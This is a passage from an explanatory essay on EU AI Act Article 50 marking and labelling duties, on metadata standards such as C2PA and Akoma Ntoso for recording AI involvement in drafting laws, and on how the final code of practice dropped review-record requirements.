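      <eventRef date="2027-06-01" type="amendment" source="#act9"/>
    </lifecycle>
    <textualMod type="substitution">
      <source href="#act9"/>
      <destination href="#sec_14"/>
      <old>detecting</old>
      <new>confirming</new>
    </textualMod>
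    <proprietary source="#draftingOffice">
      <x:aiUse passage="#sec_14" system="DraftModel 2"
               task="first draft" checkedBy="#ruiz"/>
    </proprietary>
  </meta>
  <body>
    <section eId="sec_14"> ... </section>
  </body>
</act>
```

The "lifecycle" block lists the events that produced new versions of the act. The "textualMod" block identifies the amending act, the section it changed, and the old and new words. A C2PA hash can't provide this comparison. The "workflow" block can list each step in an act's passage, with its date, the body responsible and the outcome.

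An act's author is normally the legislature, so this field identifies who approved the text, not who wrote it. Akoma Ntoso has categories for people, organisations, roles and objects, but no standard field for an AI system's part in the drafting. Publishers can put extra information in the "proprietary" block, and the "aiUse" line inside it is invented. Because every section has an identifier, such a line could specify which sections a model drafted, giving much more detail than a label on the whole document.

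But if every drafting office invented its own line for recording AI use, nobody could search several countries' laws for one model's mistakes. The EU's institutions could solve this for their own texts by agreeing on one set of terms. Each office would also have to decide whether to publish the line or keep it only in its drafting system.

*c2pa-structured-text*, another software library, shows how to put a manifest in an XML comment, so an Akoma Ntoso file could include signed evidence of who supplied its drafting information. The publisher would have to sign the file again after every amendment, because any new wording would change the hash.

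### What AI companies must mark

C2PA and Akoma Ntoso are voluntary, but Article 50 is law. Its second paragraph requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That extension has ended, so the duty now covers those systems too. The longer delays in the Omnibus, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk AI systems.

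*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how companies can comply with the labelling rule. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that follow it add signed metadata and an invisible watermark to text in a Word document, PDF or web file. The law firm Cooley, analysing the second draft in *EU AI Act* (2026), expected companies to use C2PA or an equivalent for the metadata. Text in a chat window needs only the watermark under the code, on the grounds that free-form text can't carry metadata, although C2PA's invisible characters are meant to let it do so.

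A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a model leaves by slightly favouring some words over others. It needs a certain amount of text, so the code exempts anything under 200 tokens. Ana's paragraph would probably be just long enough for a watermark, but the sentence with the reporting duty would be too short if she asked for it alone.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out several more exemptions. Source code and the comments in it need no mark, so the rule would not have helped anyone trace a faulty kernel commit. Spelling and grammar corrections are also exempt, as are AI translations. The translation exemption matters for EU law because its versions in 24 languages are equally authentic. A translation tool could change "detecting" to "confirming" in one version and would not have to mark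 the text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the rule.

A watermark can show a reviewer that a particular company's system probably wrote a passage, but little else. The European Commission says that marking is about how content was made, not who made it, and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. They also don't have to keep a full history of the content. The code encourages them to record the system's name and the time but does not generally commit them to keeping prompts.

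The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), a copy of the code's first draft, was more ambitious. It would have had companies record each human or AI step in a text's history where technically feasible. It also proposed a signed certificate for text that couldn't carry metadata securely. With both measures, a reviewer might have traced Ana's paragraph through the lawyer's edit.

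The final code helps reviewers who examine a document many years later. A company that retires a detection tool must replace it with one that can still read the old marks, and a company that closes must give its tool to the authorities. But detection still depends on the watermark surviving editing, and Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks in shorter free-form text may be less reliable. Companies may therefore limit access to detection results for such text to verified experts, such as regulators and researchers.

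### What publishers must label

The fourth paragraph of Article 50 applies to organisations and professionals who use AI, including public authorities. They must disclose that a text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty also took effect on 2 August, and the extension for older systems does not apply to it. The code provides icons with the words "AI generated" and "AI modified". A publisher may label just the affected part of a text.

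A publisher needs no label if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's interpretation, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which includes checking the facts. A grammar check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. If somebody uses AI to make a substantive change after the final approval, the exception no longer applies.

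In one of the Commission's examples, which is close to the work of a water regulator, a public safety warning written by an AI system needs no label if an official approved it before it went out and the agency takes responsibility for it. An AI-written storm warning that a weather institute posts without such a review must be labelled.

It is less clear whether the rule covers laws and regulations. The guidelines define published text broadly, and their list of public-interest topics includes public administration, justice and environmental protection. But the text must also be meant to inform, which the Commission explains as communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. A regulation mainly sets out what people must do, but a government publishes it in a gazette so that people can find out what the law is. None of the Commission's examples of public-interest text is a statute, regulation or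 judgment. An explanatory note or a press release about a new law would fit the definition much more easily.

The answer may make little practical difference, because most official texts would qualify for the exception. Lawyers examine a regulation before a minister signs it, and the ministry takes responsibility for it. A member of parliament who checks an AI-written motion, like those the detector flagged in Sweden, and takes responsibility for it wouldn't need a label either. The exception wouldn't cover an official text that nobody had properly checked. If EU law had applied to them, the two US court orders that reached the docket without the usual review would have fallen into this group. But people who publish an unreviewed draft by accident are unlikely to remember to label it.

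### What they must write down about the review

Under the final code, publishers that rely on the exception must record the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility. They must also keep an overview of the procedures and staff they use for reviews. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial standards instead. The code explicitly exempts publishers from documenting individual reviews, although they may record what a review involved and what the AI system did.

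| Record | First draft, December 2025 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds editorial responsibility | Yes | Yes |
| General review procedures and staff | Yes | Yes |
| Date of each review and approval | Yes | No |
| Reference to the approved version | Yes | No |
| What the AI system did | Optional | Optional |

As Cooley noted, the second draft in March had already dropped the date and the reference to the approved version. According to CEPIC's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), the Commission said it had streamlined the draft to give signatories more flexibility and reduce the burden of compliance. That burden is a reasonable concern for a newspaper that publishes hundreds of articles a day, but a less persuasive one for a ministry, which issues far fewer regulations and already dates and files the final version of each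 one.

### For and against the exception

The best argument for the exception is that readers mostly need to know whether someone takes responsibility for a text. If an expert has checked a flood warning and the agency takes responsibility for it, a label might make people doubt a warning they should follow. Labels would also become less useful if they appeared on every document an AI system had helped write, since most offices now use such systems. The exception also gives publishers a reason to review AI text properly, because they must label any text that doesn't qualify.

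The code's own account of the label doesn't fit this argument very well. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, the label is meant to tell people that a text has an artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy. An editor's review can make a text more trustworthy without changing its origin, so if readers have an interest in the origin itself, they still have it after the review.

The exception also exempts the texts that later reviewers are most likely to examine. Regulations, safety warnings and official guidance nearly always qualify because they have a responsible body and some form of review. The regulator whose wording delayed a contamination warning therefore need not label its text, although a website that posts unchecked articles with no one responsible for them must. As with the kernel's tag, a reviewer three years later could not tell from a missing label whether AI had contributed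 to the text.

Restoring the label would only partly solve this, because an icon on the water rule would help answer almost none of the reviewer's five questions. Losing the date and the approved version is more serious, because without them nobody can easily check whether a publisher was entitled to the exception.

Suppose a lawyer at the regulator reviews Ana's paragraph on 3 March, when it still contains "detecting", and the head of the agency approves it. On 5 March a communications officer asks an AI tool to shorten the rule for publication, and the tool replaces "detecting" with "confirming". The change is substantive and comes after the final approval, so the exception no longer applies. If the rule counts as text that informs the public, it needs a label.

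With the records described in the first draft of the code, the reviewer could compare the version approved on 3 March with the published rule and find the changed word in minutes. Under the final code, the regulator could produce the name of the responsible official and a description of its review procedure. Both would be accurate, but they would not show that the lawyer had approved a different sentence.
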